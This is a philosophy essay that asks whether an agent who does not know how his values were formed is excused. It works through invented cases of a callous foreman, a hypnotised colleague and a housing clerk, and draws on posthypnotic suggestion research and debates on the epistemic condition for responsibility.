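# Moral responsibility when an agent does not know how its values were formed

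## What is being asked when we ask whether unknown origins excuse?

A person is morally responsible for an action if others can properly praise or blame him for it. One possible excuse is that he acted on values whose origin he does not know. For example, Ray runs a building crew and despises weakness. When an apprentice asks to leave early on the day after his grandmother's funeral, Ray mocks him in front of the others until the boy picks up his tools again. Ray's contempt is sincere, but he cannot say where it came from. He may have learned it from his father, at school or on the first crew he worked on, or it may have grown out of a naturally hard temper.

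Most people would blame Ray without first hearing his life story. He might answer that he never picked this value and does not know what gave it to him. Does that lessen the blame? If it does, the reason might be the ignorance itself, or something that often goes along with it, such as how he acquired the value or his being unable by now to do anything about it. Someone could hold that having a value planted by trickery excuses a person, and still think that the person's ignorance of the trick adds nothing to the excuse.

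### Two senses of responsibility

The answer depends partly on what blaming Ray involves. In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces to his debate with Susan Wolf. Wolf had objected that some theories yield a superficial kind of responsibility because they look only at whether an act comes from the agent's "real self". Watson denied that this kind is superficial but said it is only part of responsibility.

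An act is attributable to a person when it comes from his values and so shows something morally significant about him. Ray's mockery is attributable to him because it shows how little he thinks he owes a grieving boy. Accountability concerns how other people may respond, such as by resenting him, demanding an apology, or perhaps punishing him. Watson thought that fairness matters for accountability in a way that it does not for attributability, because this sort of blame burdens the person who receives it, and it may be wrong to burden someone who had no decent chance of meeting the standard.

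An action can be attributable to someone who is not fully accountable for it. Robert Harris, a murderer whose life Watson had discussed in earlier work, was abused as a child. Levy (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, grants that the attitudes Harris expressed in his crimes were his own and that he may never have had a real chance to become a better person. On those facts, the killings are attributable to Harris, but it may still be unfair to hold him fully accountable for them.

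It is harder to find a clear case of accountability without attributability. Levy, setting out Watson's view, describes a doctor who harms her patients because she lacks skill. Her blunder may reveal nothing about her values, but she is still accountable if she took the post knowing what it required and could have turned it down. However, her decision to take the post does seem attributable to her, so the example does not really show accountability without attributability.

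The philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith deny that there are two senses of responsibility. They hold that attributability is the only kind, and that control matters only to whether a sanction would be fair. Levy, by contrast, thinks that calling a person bad differs from calling him blameworthy, and he points out that even his opponents see faults in people without blaming them, as when a passing mental illness causes the fault. This is a good point against anyone who says that all negative assessment is blame, though Scanlon can answer that a passing illness does not show what the person is like. The distinction is useful whoever is right, because anyone who claims that unknown origins excuse Ray has to say whether they make it false that he is callous or remove other people's right to be angry with him and ask for amends.

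### Justification, excuse and exemption

In ordinary speech, "excuse" covers nearly any defence, but Austin (1956) used it more narrowly. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but accepts only partial responsibility, or none. In Austin's example, a person who has dropped a tea-tray might say "An emotional storm was about to break out", which is a justification because dropping the tray prevented something worse, or "There was a wasp", which is an excuse.

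Ray's plea is not a justification, because where his contempt came from has no bearing on whether it was decent to mock the apprentice. He might have a justification if, say, the apprentice were holding up a wall and only a taunt would keep him at it.

Excusing someone also differs from exempting him. An excuse removes or reduces blame for one act of a person who is otherwise open to blame, while an exemption puts a person outside blame in general, at least for a time. The labels are Watson's, but the contrast goes back to *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), which bases its account of responsibility on the importance people attach to one another's attitudes. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Resentment is a response to the quality of the other person's will,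 meaning the regard, ill will or indifference that his act expresses.

Strawson sorted pleas by how they affect resentment. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" show only that this particular injury was consistent with the agent's having regard for us, and we can still demand that regard from him. By contrast, someone who accepts the plea "He's only a child" stops making the demand and takes up what Strawson called the objective attitude, thinking about managing, treating or training the person and no longer about quarrelling with him. Strawson listed "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion", next to "He wasn't himself", among the pleas that suspend our usual attitudes only for a while. He put the person who had been "peculiarly unfortunate in his formative circumstances" with the lasting cases.

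Ray's plea does not clearly belong to either of Strawson's groups. It resembles "He didn't know", which excuses a man who unknowingly stands on my hand because his ignorance shows that he meant no harm. Ray's ignorance of his own past does not show this, since he meant to humiliate the boy and did. Nor does it make him someone we cannot reason or quarrel with, like a very small child. Strawson offered his grouping as a rough one, so a plea that fits neither group might still be good, but it needs its own argument.

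### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that a person must meet two conditions to be responsible for an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes them as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition is that the person had the right kind of control over the act, which a man lacks if someone shoves him into a passer-by. The epistemic condition is that the person knew, or should have known, certain things about the act. Suppose a man presses what he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing. He fails the epistemic condition unless he should have known what the switch would do.

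Philosophers have long disagreed about what the right kind of control is. A natural answer is that the agent must have been able to do otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample. Jones decides on his own to do something; Black, who wants him to do it, stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers, but never has to. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics have asked how Black could be sure in advance what Jones would do without assuming that prior causes already fixed it, which is the point in dispute. Those persuaded by the example often look at how the action actually came about. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in the most influential account of this type, require among other things that the process behind the action be responsive to reasons. A person moved by an irresistible urge, unlike an ordinary agent, would do the same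 whatever reasons there were. For Ray, this depends on such things as whether he would have relented if the boy had fainted, or if an older workman had taken him aside and told him to stop.

As to knowledge, philosophers have proposed four things of which a blameworthy agent may have to be aware:

- what he is doing, under a description that fits
- its moral significance
- its likely consequences
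- the alternatives open to him

Ray knows that he is mocking the boy, that it will hurt, and that he could have said yes instead. It is less clear whether he is aware of the act's moral significance. On one view, the epistemic condition requires him to believe that the act is wrong, and he may not believe this, because he thinks a bit of ridicule does boys good. On a rival view, he only needs to be aware of the features that make it wrong, whatever he thinks of them, and he knows that he is humiliating someone in mourning. So two people who agree on all the facts about Ray may disagree about whether he meets the epistemic condition.

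The source of the agent's values is not among the four proposals. Its absence carries some weight but is not decisive, because philosophers dispute several of them. Ignorance of origins might also bear on responsibility through control. Levy argues that control requires knowledge: we crush blades of grass as we walk, but we do not control this, because we do not know that we are doing it or how. Someone might try to extend this argument from acts to the shaping of values, and say that a person has no control over influences he has never noticed.

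Ignorance does not always excuse. If the man at the treadmill had thrown away the instructions unread, most philosophers would say that his mistake was his own fault and that he may be to blame for the woman's injuries. So even if not knowing the source of one's values could be an excuse, we would still need to ask whether Ray should have looked into where his came from.

### Acting on a basic value and giving in to an impulse

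Ray's contempt for weakness is what the following sections call a basic value, a standing concern that guides many of a person's choices and that he does not hold merely as a means to something else. It affects whom Ray hires, how he brings up his sons and what he says to his wife when she is ill, and he would keep it even if it slowed down the building of houses. Pro-attitude is the wider term for any state that inclines a person towards something. A craving for a cigarette, for example, is a pro-attitude but not a basic value.

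Dana, who runs the crew on the next site, thinks apprentices deserve patience. After a bad night she snaps at one, hears herself doing it and is ashamed. Unlike Ray, who endorses what he acted on, Dana acted on an impulse she rejects.

Frankfurt's best-known illustration of this difference is a pair of drug addicts, both with a craving strong enough to make them take the drug whatever they think of it. The willing addict is glad to have the craving, while the unwilling addict hates it and, when he acts on it anyway, is "helplessly violated by his own desires". The idea is that the willing addict has made the craving his own and may be responsible for acting on it, whereas the unwilling addict may not be. Frankfurt explained the difference by the addicts' desires about their desires. Watson objected that we can also ask whether these higher desires are the person's own, and ask the same about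 any desires above them. He proposed looking instead at whether a desire agrees with what the person values.

This doesn't mean that disapproving of an impulse is enough to excuse acting on it. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert 2009) describes a man who neglects an obligation because a trivial pastime keeps tempting him. He disapproves of the temptation but gives in to it. Talbert, borrowing an idea from Watson, says that the man is seduced more than overpowered, and that seduction needs some cooperation from the person who yields. This seems right about Dana as well. She may have less to answer for than Ray, but she is not in the position of the unwilling addict.

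The difference matters because many familiar excuses fit impulses better than values. The unwilling addict can condemn his craving and wish it gone. But a person's basic values are part of how he decides what to condemn. Ray's better judgement agrees with his contempt for weakness, so he cannot say that the contempt overcame it.

We can, however, ask Ray to defend his contempt. According to Levy, Scanlon and Smith emphasize that it makes no sense to ask a man to justify his height, but we can ask him to justify his political views or fundamental values, since these are supposed to be responsive to reasons. A person can defend a value, or fail to, without knowing where he got it. Ray might be able to argue at length that boys need toughening without being able to say how he came to think so.

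### Four things that tend to go together

Ray's case contains four separate facts, and one can change any of them while leaving the others more or less alone.

One question is how the value arose. A second foreman could have exactly Ray's contempt because somebody tampered with his mind while he slept last month. Neither man can name the source of his value, and they behave the same way on site.

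Another question is whether the agent knows how the value arose. Suppose Ray finds old letters in which his father describes, with satisfaction, how he trained the softness out of his son. Ray now knows how his value arose, but its strength and history haven't changed.

Another consideration is how well the value fits the rest of the person's outlook. Ray's contempt fits well, since he also admires endurance, distrusts doctors and dislikes complaints. In an otherwise gentle man whose other commitments all conflicted with it, the same contempt would seem more foreign to his character.

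The last question is whether the agent can now assess the value and revise it. One version of Ray could change his mind over a few months of talking with someone he respected. Another could not consider the objection at all, because he would see every argument for mercy as more weakness.

Well-known examples tend to change several of these at once. Wolf's JoJo is the son of an evil dictator who raised him to be a sadistic tyrant like himself, and JoJo is content to be one. His upbringing was dreadful, and it also left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Wolf's argument rests on this incapacity, though readers who feel that JoJo is not to blame may think his childhood is what excuses him. Talbert stresses that the childhood matters to Wolf's argument only indirectly, because it produced the incapacity. JoJo presumably knows who raised him, so his excuse, if he has one, is not ignorance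 of where his values came from.

Philosophers disagree about which of the four factors can matter in its own right. Historicists hold that how an agent came by his values bears directly on his responsibility for acting on them, while structuralists hold that only his present psychology does. Knowledge of origins is hard to place in either view because it is a present state of mind about a past event. The cases in the following sections vary the four factors one at a time, as far as possible. The first is a person who carries out a hypnotist's instruction. All four factors are usually unfavourable in his case: the impulse came from someone else, he does not remember this, the impulse may have little to do with anything he cares about, and he is in a poor position to examine it.

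## Why is posthypnotic suggestion thought to excuse, and does the comparison reach values?

A posthypnotic suggestion is an instruction that a hypnotist gives during hypnosis for the subject to carry out later. The hypnotist usually begins by relaxing the subject and testing how responsive he is. Next he gives the instruction and names a cue for it. He may add that the subject will remember nothing of the session. The subject wakes up and talks normally, and when the cue comes he does what the hypnotist said. Orne (1969), in *On the Nature of the Posthypnotic Suggestion*, describes a typical subject, who nods each time the hypnotist takes off his glasses and appears not to notice.

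Subjects who do notice may sincerely give a false reason for what they did. Hippolyte Bernheim, a professor of medicine at Nancy, gave demonstrations that Sigmund Freud watched in 1889 and described late in life. In one, the doctor told a hypnotised patient to meet him with an open umbrella when he next came into the ward and hold it over his head. The patient did so. When the doctor asked why, the patient said, with some embarrassment, that the doctor might want to open his umbrella indoors before going out, since it was raining.

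Orne's *On the mechanism of posthypnotic amnesia* (1966) reports that many people carry out suggestions that they remember. They say that they felt compelled to follow the instruction, rather than making up a reason, and some realise what they are doing only when they are half-way through. The psychologist Amanda Barnier, in Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*, calls this feeling a "break in authorship", because people feel that the response is happening to them and that they are not causing it.

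A feeling of compulsion is not proof of compulsion, though. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, points out that someone could feel wholly under the hypnotist's control and still be able to stop if asked to do something he disliked. Not everyone responds to posthypnotic suggestion, either. Barnier and McConkey (1998), in *Post-Hypnotic Suggestion, Amnesia, and Hypnotisability*, analysed the results of 4,753 Australian students on a standard test of responsiveness to hypnosis and found that posthypnotic suggestion was one of the relatively difficult items.

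### Bernheim and Freud

Bernheim at first held that a hypnotised person was an automaton who would comply with any suggestion. A rival school at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, led by the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot, reported that even deeply hypnotised people refused suggestions they found disagreeable. Orne, who traces the dispute, notes that Bernheim later took a middle position. If Bernheim's early view was right, the subject's excuse is about as good as that of someone who was pushed. If the Salpêtrière school was right, a subject who does something bad has at least allowed the suggestion to take effect.

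Freud used the experiment differently, to show in *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912) that an idea can be active in someone's mind while the person is unaware of it. In the form he credited to Bernheim, a man receives an order under hypnosis, wakes with no memory of it, and at the appointed time feels an impulse to do the act and does it. Freud observed that the man becomes conscious of the idea of the act, but not of the order or the hypnotist's influence. He called a posthypnotic suggestion "a laboratory production, an artificial fact", and thought that hysterical patients supplied natural examples of the same thing. He wrote that a woman might vomit because of an idea that she was pregnant, without knowing that she had the idea.

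The hypnotised man knows what he feels like doing but not where the impulse came from, while the vomiting woman is unaware of the idea that moves her. Ray, the foreman who despises weakness, is in this respect more like the hypnotised man, since he is well aware of his contempt and ignorant only of its source. This similarity gives some support to the comparison between values and suggestions.

### Do subjects only play along?

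A sceptic might say that subjects simply do what they think the experimenter wants, which they infer from cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. In 1954 Seymour Fisher told 12 deeply hypnotised people that they would scratch their right ear whenever they heard the word "psychology". After waking they did so. An associate then came in, and they all chatted as if the experiment were over. When "psychology" came up in the conversation, only three of the 12 scratched. After the associate left, Fisher behaved as if the session had resumed, and all of them scratched again. Fisher concluded that people respond only while they believe the experiment is running.

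Orne was not convinced, because the subjects could reasonably have taken the instruction to apply only during the experiment. He and two colleagues told people that for the next 48 hours they would run a hand through their hair whenever they heard the word "experiment". The important tests came from a secretary who used the word while paying them, and from a receptionist who used it the next day. For comparison the researchers used simulators, meaning people who had repeatedly failed to enter hypnosis and who now had instructions to fool the hypnotist into thinking they were under. The hypnotist did not know who was who. Orne reports that six of the 17 hypnotised subjects responded on both days, and none of the 13 simulators did. (Other accounts of the experiment, including Damaser, Whitehouse and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral persistence in carrying out a posthypnotic suggestion beyond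 the hypnotic context*, put the number at five.)

Nicholas Spanos and his colleagues objected in 1987 that the secretary worked in the same laboratory and might have dropped hints. They had students give the cue in places unconnected to the study, and almost nobody responded, though many subjects still responded in front of the hypnotist up to a week later. Spanos took this to show that subjects act strategically to reach a goal. Damaser and colleagues reply that the hypnotised subjects still described their responses as less voluntary than the simulators did, even after the experimenters had asked everyone to be honest.

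There is some evidence that posthypnotic suggestion can create an impulse that does not depend on an audience. The psychologist Robert White once told a hypnotised student, during a lecture, to put a chair on the front desk before leaving the room. The student left without doing it, but that afternoon White saw him slip into the empty lecture room, put a chair on the desk and leave. Orne, who reports this story, tried to produce something similar in the laboratory. His subjects received the suggestion that they would pick up a blue pencil and play with it when the hypnotist took off his glasses. Later, each subject filled in a questionnaire alone, next to a box of pencils. Those who had obeyed the suggestion had a mean hypnotisability score of 8.5. Those who had not obeyed but now chose the blue pencil averaged 7.1, and those who did neither averaged 5.9. Some of those who chose the blue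 pencil only later may have been acting on the suggestion without noticing it.

In the longest-running tests, in the 1960s, Esther Damaser gave 150 addressed postcards to each of 29 students who responded moderately or strongly to hypnosis, and had them post one a day. Some received this instruction only as a posthypnotic suggestion, some only as an ordinary request while awake, and some in both forms. Students who received the request, with or without the suggestion, returned cards at slightly more than double the rate of those who received only the suggestion. The difference between suggestion and request was statistically reliable only among the moderately hypnotisable students. The five highly hypnotisable students who received only the suggestion kept posting cards for between four and 60 days.

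In the interviews afterwards, students who had received the suggestion said they thought they should post cards for as long as they felt compelled to, while those who had agreed to a request thought they should go on for as long as they could. Some participants were badly wrong about what had happened to them. One believed that the experimenter had said to stop after a week. Another, who had received only the waking request, kept forgetting to post his cards and wondered whether the experimenter had told him under hypnosis not to post them, though she had not. Bernheim's patient made the opposite mistake when he gave a reason of his own for something the hypnotist had caused.

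In 1998, Barnier and McConkey reported two further postcard experiments in *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting*. In the first, people who had received an ordinary request again sent the most cards. In the second, hypnotised subjects sent more than simulators and about as many as people who had simply been willing to help. According to Damaser and colleagues, the hypnotised subjects in both experiments described a compulsion that took little effort, whereas those who had received a request said they posted the cards because they had agreed to.

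A polite request often moves people at least as effectively as a posthypnotic suggestion, and nobody thinks a researcher's request relieves a student of responsibility for posting cards. So if a suggestion excuses, it cannot be simply because the influence is strong or because another person started it. The student who agreed to the request can say why he is posting the cards, and he can reconsider if the reason stops seeming good enough.

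### Will people do what they think is wrong?

All of these acts were harmless. It is harder to find out whether a hypnotist can make people do wrong, partly because both sides explain away the evidence against them. Orne complains that those who doubt it attribute compliance to the subject's hidden criminal tendencies, while those who believe it attribute refusal to insufficiently deep hypnosis.

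In the most alarming test, reported in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) asked people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible glass screen kept the subjects from the snake, and the experimenters secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before it was thrown. Five of the six hypnotised subjects attempted all three tasks, as did all six simulators. Five out of six people in an ordinary waking group attempted both acid tasks. Most of those who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe because responsible scientists must have taken precautions.

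Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis can produce antisocial acts, and their subjects acted during hypnosis, not after it. But the experiment shows how easily we might mistake trust in an experimenter for the power of a hypnotist. In a milder example from Orne, acquaintances who had agreed to do him a favour tended to ask "Why?" when he told them to do five push-ups, while people who had agreed to be in an experiment tended to ask "Where?"

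A 1974 experiment came closer to the question because it tested an act that some subjects thought was wrong. The researchers first established that 12 of 24 susceptible students were morally opposed to calling someone a "dirty son of a bitch" and the other 12 were not. They later suggested to all 24 that they say this to an intruder, who was secretly working with the researchers. One of the 12 opposed students did so, compared with six of the other 12. However, these figures include students who received the suggestion while awake, so they do not isolate the effect of hypnosis. The groups were also very small, and the researchers said that other findings contradicted theirs.

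Reports from clinics and laboratories also describe refusals. Orne mentions a patient who would not make a fist under deep hypnosis, though she made one without hesitation when awake. She had often got into trouble for fist-fighting as a girl. P. C. Young found that hypnotised people could resist a suggestion if they had decided to beforehand. W. R. Wells repeated the experiment and found that they could not. Orne suspected that each man's subjects had done what he expected.

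Orne also watched a counsellor at a boys' camp suggest to a kitchen hand that he interrupt the camp director's Sunday service and tell the director that his moustache looked atrocious and would have to go. The kitchen hand did this "with great aplomb". Orne thought it must have been very gratifying to have a safe excuse for speaking that way to a pompous man. He also noted that someone who believes he is powerless will believe he is not responsible, and may then do things that would otherwise have made him feel guilty. If that happened at the camp, the kitchen hand's belief that he had an excuse helped bring about the act.

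### A suggestion that changes a judgement

Most posthypnotic suggestions concern what people do. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe* (2005), the psychologists Wheatley and Haidt tried to change how people judge others' conduct. They hypnotised students and told them that they would feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word ("take" for some, "often" for others) and would not remember the instruction. The students then read short stories, some containing the word, about acts such as bribery and shoplifting, and rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 0 to 100.

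In the first experiment, Wheatley and Haidt analysed the 45 of 64 participants who did not remember the instruction. Their average wrongness rating was 73.9 when their word was present and 64.7 when it was absent. In a second experiment, the researchers analysed 63 of 94 participants and found average ratings of 73.4 with the word and 69.6 without it. That difference was statistically significant on only one of the two tests they used.

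The second experiment also included a story about Dan, a student representative who tries to choose discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Participants gave Dan 2.7 out of 100 for wrongness when the story left out the word, and 14 when it included it. Some of those whose version included the word then looked for something to hold against him. One wrote that he seemed to be "up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob". One participant who did remember the instruction said the word disgusted him anyway, and that he would wonder why and then make up a reason.

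We should not rely much on the size of these effects. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled experiments on whether disgust from an unrelated source makes moral judgements harsher. They found a small average effect, which disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The remarks about Dan are still useful because they show people defending a reaction that somebody else had induced in them, much as they might defend one of their own.

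### Strawson's two groups

Suppose a hypnotist tells Nora to call her colleague Paul a coward the next time he takes off his glasses. Nora likes Paul, and she doesn't remember the instruction. When he takes off his glasses in front of a client, she calls him a coward. He asks her why, and she says, rather puzzled, that he had seemed evasive.

Strawson would group Nora's plea with "He wasn't himself". In cases like this, he wrote, we do not resent "the man he is for the action done by the man he is not". Paul knows how Nora normally treats him, and he learns nothing new about that from the insult. Once he hears about the hypnotist, he can go back to being her friend.

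Strawson put "His mind has been systematically perverted" in the other group, with the child and the compulsive. In these cases the agent was himself when he acted, and the problem is what he is like. If someone had spent ten years teaching Nora to despise Paul and everyone like him, Paul would have no friendlier Nora to go back to. He might still decide not to resent her, but only by taking the objective attitude towards her.

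This is a problem for anyone who wants to excuse Ray by comparing him with a hypnotised subject. Ray was himself when he mocked the apprentice. If the history of his contempt helps him, it has to do so in the way that a perverted mind might, which is harder to establish. Nora only has to show that the insult did not reflect her attitude to Paul, whereas Ray would have to show that something about him makes blame inappropriate even though the mockery reflected his attitude perfectly. He may not want to succeed, since other people would then stop taking his opinions about apprentices seriously. Strawson did not say what distinguishes a perverted mind from a merely bad one, or whether it matters if someone perverted it on purpose.

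### Hospers and the unconscious

Some mid-century philosophers, the best known being John Hospers in the 1950s, thought psychoanalysis had shown that Nora is no different from everybody else. Hospers held that unconscious conflicts from early childhood determine what people want and decide, and that the reasons they give are rationalisations, rather like the patient's remark about the rain. He accepted that in everyday life we can distinguish the acts people are responsible for from the ones they aren't. But he thought that when we ask where their character came from, nobody is responsible, and a person who overcomes a bad start is only luckier than one who does not.

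Freud's use of the hypnosis experiment supports the claim that some ideas are both active and unconscious, but most decisions could still have nothing to do with such ideas. For his broader claim, Hospers relied on psychoanalytic theory, much of which is in dispute. Strawson answered arguments of this kind more generally. He argued that we suspend resentment towards people because their condition is abnormal, and that it cannot be true that everyone's condition is abnormal.

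Hospers could reply that his argument does not depend on abnormality. Perhaps Nora is excused because she lacked control. If so, everyone might have the same excuse, however normal they are. This seems a fair reply to Strawson, but it leaves no role for ignorance. On Hospers's view, a patient who learned in analysis exactly how her character had formed would be no more responsible for its sources than before. His argument concerns how people are formed, and philosophers have since restated it in terms of ordinary upbringing, without the psychoanalysis.

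### The argument from analogy

To see whether the comparison works, we can set it out as an argument:

1. Nora is not to blame for insulting Paul on the hypnotist's cue.
2. The reason is that she was moved by something that came from outside her, and she did not know where it came from.
3. Ray was also moved by something that came from outside him, namely his contempt for weakness, and he does not know where it came from.
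4. So Ray is not to blame for mocking the apprentice.

Premise 3 is disputable, because Ray's contempt may come partly from his own choices. But it matters more whether premise 2 correctly explains why Nora has an excuse. We can test premise 2 by changing one feature of her case at a time.

Suppose that Nora remembers the session, as many of Orne's subjects did. If she cannot resist the urge to insult Paul, she is still excused, even though she knows where it came from. If she could have kept quiet, she is more to blame than in the original story, because she knew the urge had nothing to do with Paul and she could have left the room. Her ignorance in the original story therefore reduced her blame, because it left her without a reason to distrust what she felt. Ray already has such reasons. He can see the boy's face, and this should make him doubt his contempt more than anything he might learn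 about his father.

If Nora had blurted out the insult because of a bad reaction to a new medicine, with no hypnotist involved, her excuse would seem just as good, so it does not depend on another person having interfered with her. It is also doubtful that interference is enough. Suppose Nora has privately thought Paul a coward for years but has been too polite to say so. The suggestion may still excuse her for saying it in front of a client, but Paul now has good reason to be hurt, because the low opinion is hers. In the terms of the previous section, the opinion is attributable to her even if she is not accountable for the outburst. The camp's kitchen hand was perhaps in a similar position.

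This suggests that Nora is excused in large part because the insult doesn't fit the rest of her outlook. The hypnotist gave her a single command, which had nothing to do with what she thinks of Paul. Ray's contempt, however, is part of the outlook we would use to judge whether one of his impulses was out of character. Nora will be horrified and disown the insult if she finds out about the hypnotist, whereas Ray may well be grateful if he finds out that his father trained the softness out of him.

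Nora and Ray also lack different pieces of knowledge. Nora does not know why she insulted Paul, and the reason she gives is false. Ray knows he mocked the boy because he despised him for asking, but he cannot explain how he came to despise that sort of thing. Premise 2 treats these as the same kind of ignorance. People may often be wrong about their reasons outside hypnosis too, but this would put them in Nora's position only for the acts they were wrong about.

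The remaining difference is that Nora had a second or two to examine an urge she had no reason to expect, while Ray has had years to think about his contempt and plenty of occasions to do so. The version of Ray who cannot even consider an objection is somewhat like a hypnotized subject who cannot resist. But his excuse would then be that he is unable to change, and that excuse would be no weaker if he knew exactly where his contempt came from.

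The evidence that people resist suggestions they find immoral is weak, but it is another problem for the argument. If a person's moral objections would normally stop her from carrying out a suggestion, then her carrying it out is some reason to think she did not object very strongly, which makes premise 1 less secure. We cannot be sure of this in any particular case, because 11 students refusing to use the insult does not prove that the twelfth could have refused. A defender of the argument can also stipulate that Nora could not resist, and philosophers who use hypnosis as an example usually have something like this in mind. But her inability would then be enough to explain why she is not to blame, and the argument would not need premise 2.

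The same evidence suggests that basic values are not much like posthypnotic suggestions. In the 1974 experiment, what the students thought about the insult seems to have influenced whether the suggestion had any effect. If so, the students were accepting or rejecting the suggestion on the basis of their values. Wheatley and Haidt's work complicates this a little, because their participants did not reject the suggested disgust and in some cases based a moral judgement on it. But the disgust was a brief feeling triggered by one word, not a standing concern, and it did not significantly affect the participants' views of other things mentioned in the stories, such as shopping malls.

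A posthypnotic suggestion might turn into something more like a value. Orne describes telling a biology student, under deep hypnosis, to run his hand over his head whenever he said or thought "seal", a word chosen because the student hardly ever thought about seals. About six weeks later, the student came back with a red spot on his forehead, where the heel of his hand had been resting while he read. He had gone through all the library's books on seals, complained that there were not more, and talked to his wife about keeping a seal in their apartment. Orne had not suggested any interest in seals, and thought that the suggestion had come to serve the student's own needs.

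If the student had stolen one of the library's books, the suggestion would help to explain why he wanted a book about seals, but not why he was willing to steal one. He could also hardly claim that he was not himself, since by then he was very interested in seals. It seems that we would blame him much as we would blame any other enthusiast, and that learning about the hypnosis would make the theft odder but not much more excusable.

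A defender of the comparison could reasonably reply that the insult clashed with Nora's outlook only because the hypnotist had left nearly all of that outlook alone. If he had replaced all of it, nothing would have clashed, and it would be strange if interfering with her more gave her less of an excuse. We might answer that the new Nora would have a different excuse, for example that she could no longer see what was wrong with humiliating people. Or we might say that interference on such a scale excuses by itself, whatever abilities it leaves her with. Hypnosis experiments cannot help us choose between these answers, because their subjects keep their own values. But neither answer relies on Nora's not knowing what the hypnotist did.

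## Does not knowing where one's values came from excuse by itself?

Owen works on the front desk of a housing association, and he despises people who owe money. Mrs Doyle, a tenant, is a month behind because she had to pay for a funeral, and she asks him for more time. The rules let him give it, but he refuses, loudly enough for the waiting room to hear, and tells her that decent people pay what they owe. He has no idea how he came to feel this way about debtors.

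Nora insulted her colleague on a hypnotist's cue. She was less to blame because she did not know about the hypnotist and so had no reason to distrust her urge. One could make a stronger claim about Owen, that not knowing where his contempt came from excuses him by itself, no matter who or what gave it to him.

### What Owen does not know

Ignorance excuses most clearly when it concerns what the person is doing. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) gives the example of Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee because she thinks it is sugar. Like the man who mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, she has an excuse unless the mistake was her own fault. Owen, by contrast, knows that he is refusing, that other people can hear, that Mrs Doyle minds, and that he could have said yes. If he learned that his contempt came from his father, or from a technician with a machine,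 he would not have to correct any of these beliefs.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers often equate ignorance with lacking a true belief, rather than with lacking knowledge in a stricter sense. An example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, shows why. Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. Dorfman was not justified in believing the chemist, so he did not know, in the strict sense, that the powder was arsenic. But his belief was true, and he is as much to blame as if he had known.

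By this standard, Owen could be ignorant of the source of his contempt in two ways. He might have no belief about it, or he might have a false one, for example that he learned it from twenty years of listening to tenants' excuses. The false belief is more likely to affect what he does, because he will treat his contempt as something experience taught him.

Owen also thinks that he did nothing wrong. This is a different kind of ignorance, since a man could know where his contempt came from and still think it justified, or not know and be ashamed of it. But many people with badly formed values also have mistaken moral views, so it matters whether having such views excuses them.

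### Does a mistaken moral view excuse?

Rosen generalizes from cases like Anne's. As Harman reports his view, a wrong act done from ignorance "is not a locus of original responsibility", which means we can blame the person for the act only if we can blame them for the ignorance. Rosen thinks this applies to ignorance about right and wrong just as it does to ignorance about cyanide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs an argument that Michael Zimmerman first published in 1997. People cannot decide at will what to believe. So Owen is to blame for his mistaken view of debtors only if it results from something he did or failed to do earlier, such as throwing away a leaflet about hardship without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith called this a benighting act, meaning one by which a person keeps himself ignorant. But Owen is to blame for throwing away the leaflet only if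 he knew at the time that he shouldn't. If he didn't know, we have to look for an earlier benighting act, and so on, until we find something he did knowing it was wrong. In many cases there may be no such act, and then the person is not to blame for any of it.

Harman and Nomy Arpaly reject this conclusion. Harman takes the rival view of the epistemic condition, on which an agent meets it by being aware of what makes the act wrong. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is doing wrong. She gives Huck credit because he responds to Jim as a fellow human being, whatever his official opinions. Owen is the reverse of Huck, because his conscience is clear but he sees that he is hurting Mrs Doyle and does not care.

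According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Levy changed his view on this. In 2011 he agreed with Zimmerman and Rosen that a blameworthy person must be aware that he is doing wrong. By 2014 he required only that the person be conscious of the facts that give the act its moral significance, as Owen was.

We do not have to settle this dispute here, because Owen's ignorance of his past makes no direct difference on either view. Suppose he finds his father's diary and learns exactly how he acquired his contempt for debtors, but still thinks they deserve it. If Rosen is right, Owen had an excuse before he read the diary, because he reached his mistaken view without ever knowingly doing wrong. That excuse is just as good afterwards, unless the diary makes him realise that he ought to think again. If Harman and Arpaly are right,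 he has no excuse whether or not he has read the diary.

### Hidden evidence

Ignorance of origins might still excuse indirectly, by hiding evidence that a value is unreliable. If someone secretly tampers with a shopkeeper's scales and the shopkeeper overcharges his customers, we excuse him because he had no reason to check the scales. Suppose a debt-collection firm sent a technician to implant Owen's contempt while he slept last night, to make the front desk tougher. If Owen had known this, he would have had good reason to doubt his reaction to Mrs Doyle, but he feels as if he has always known what debtors are like.

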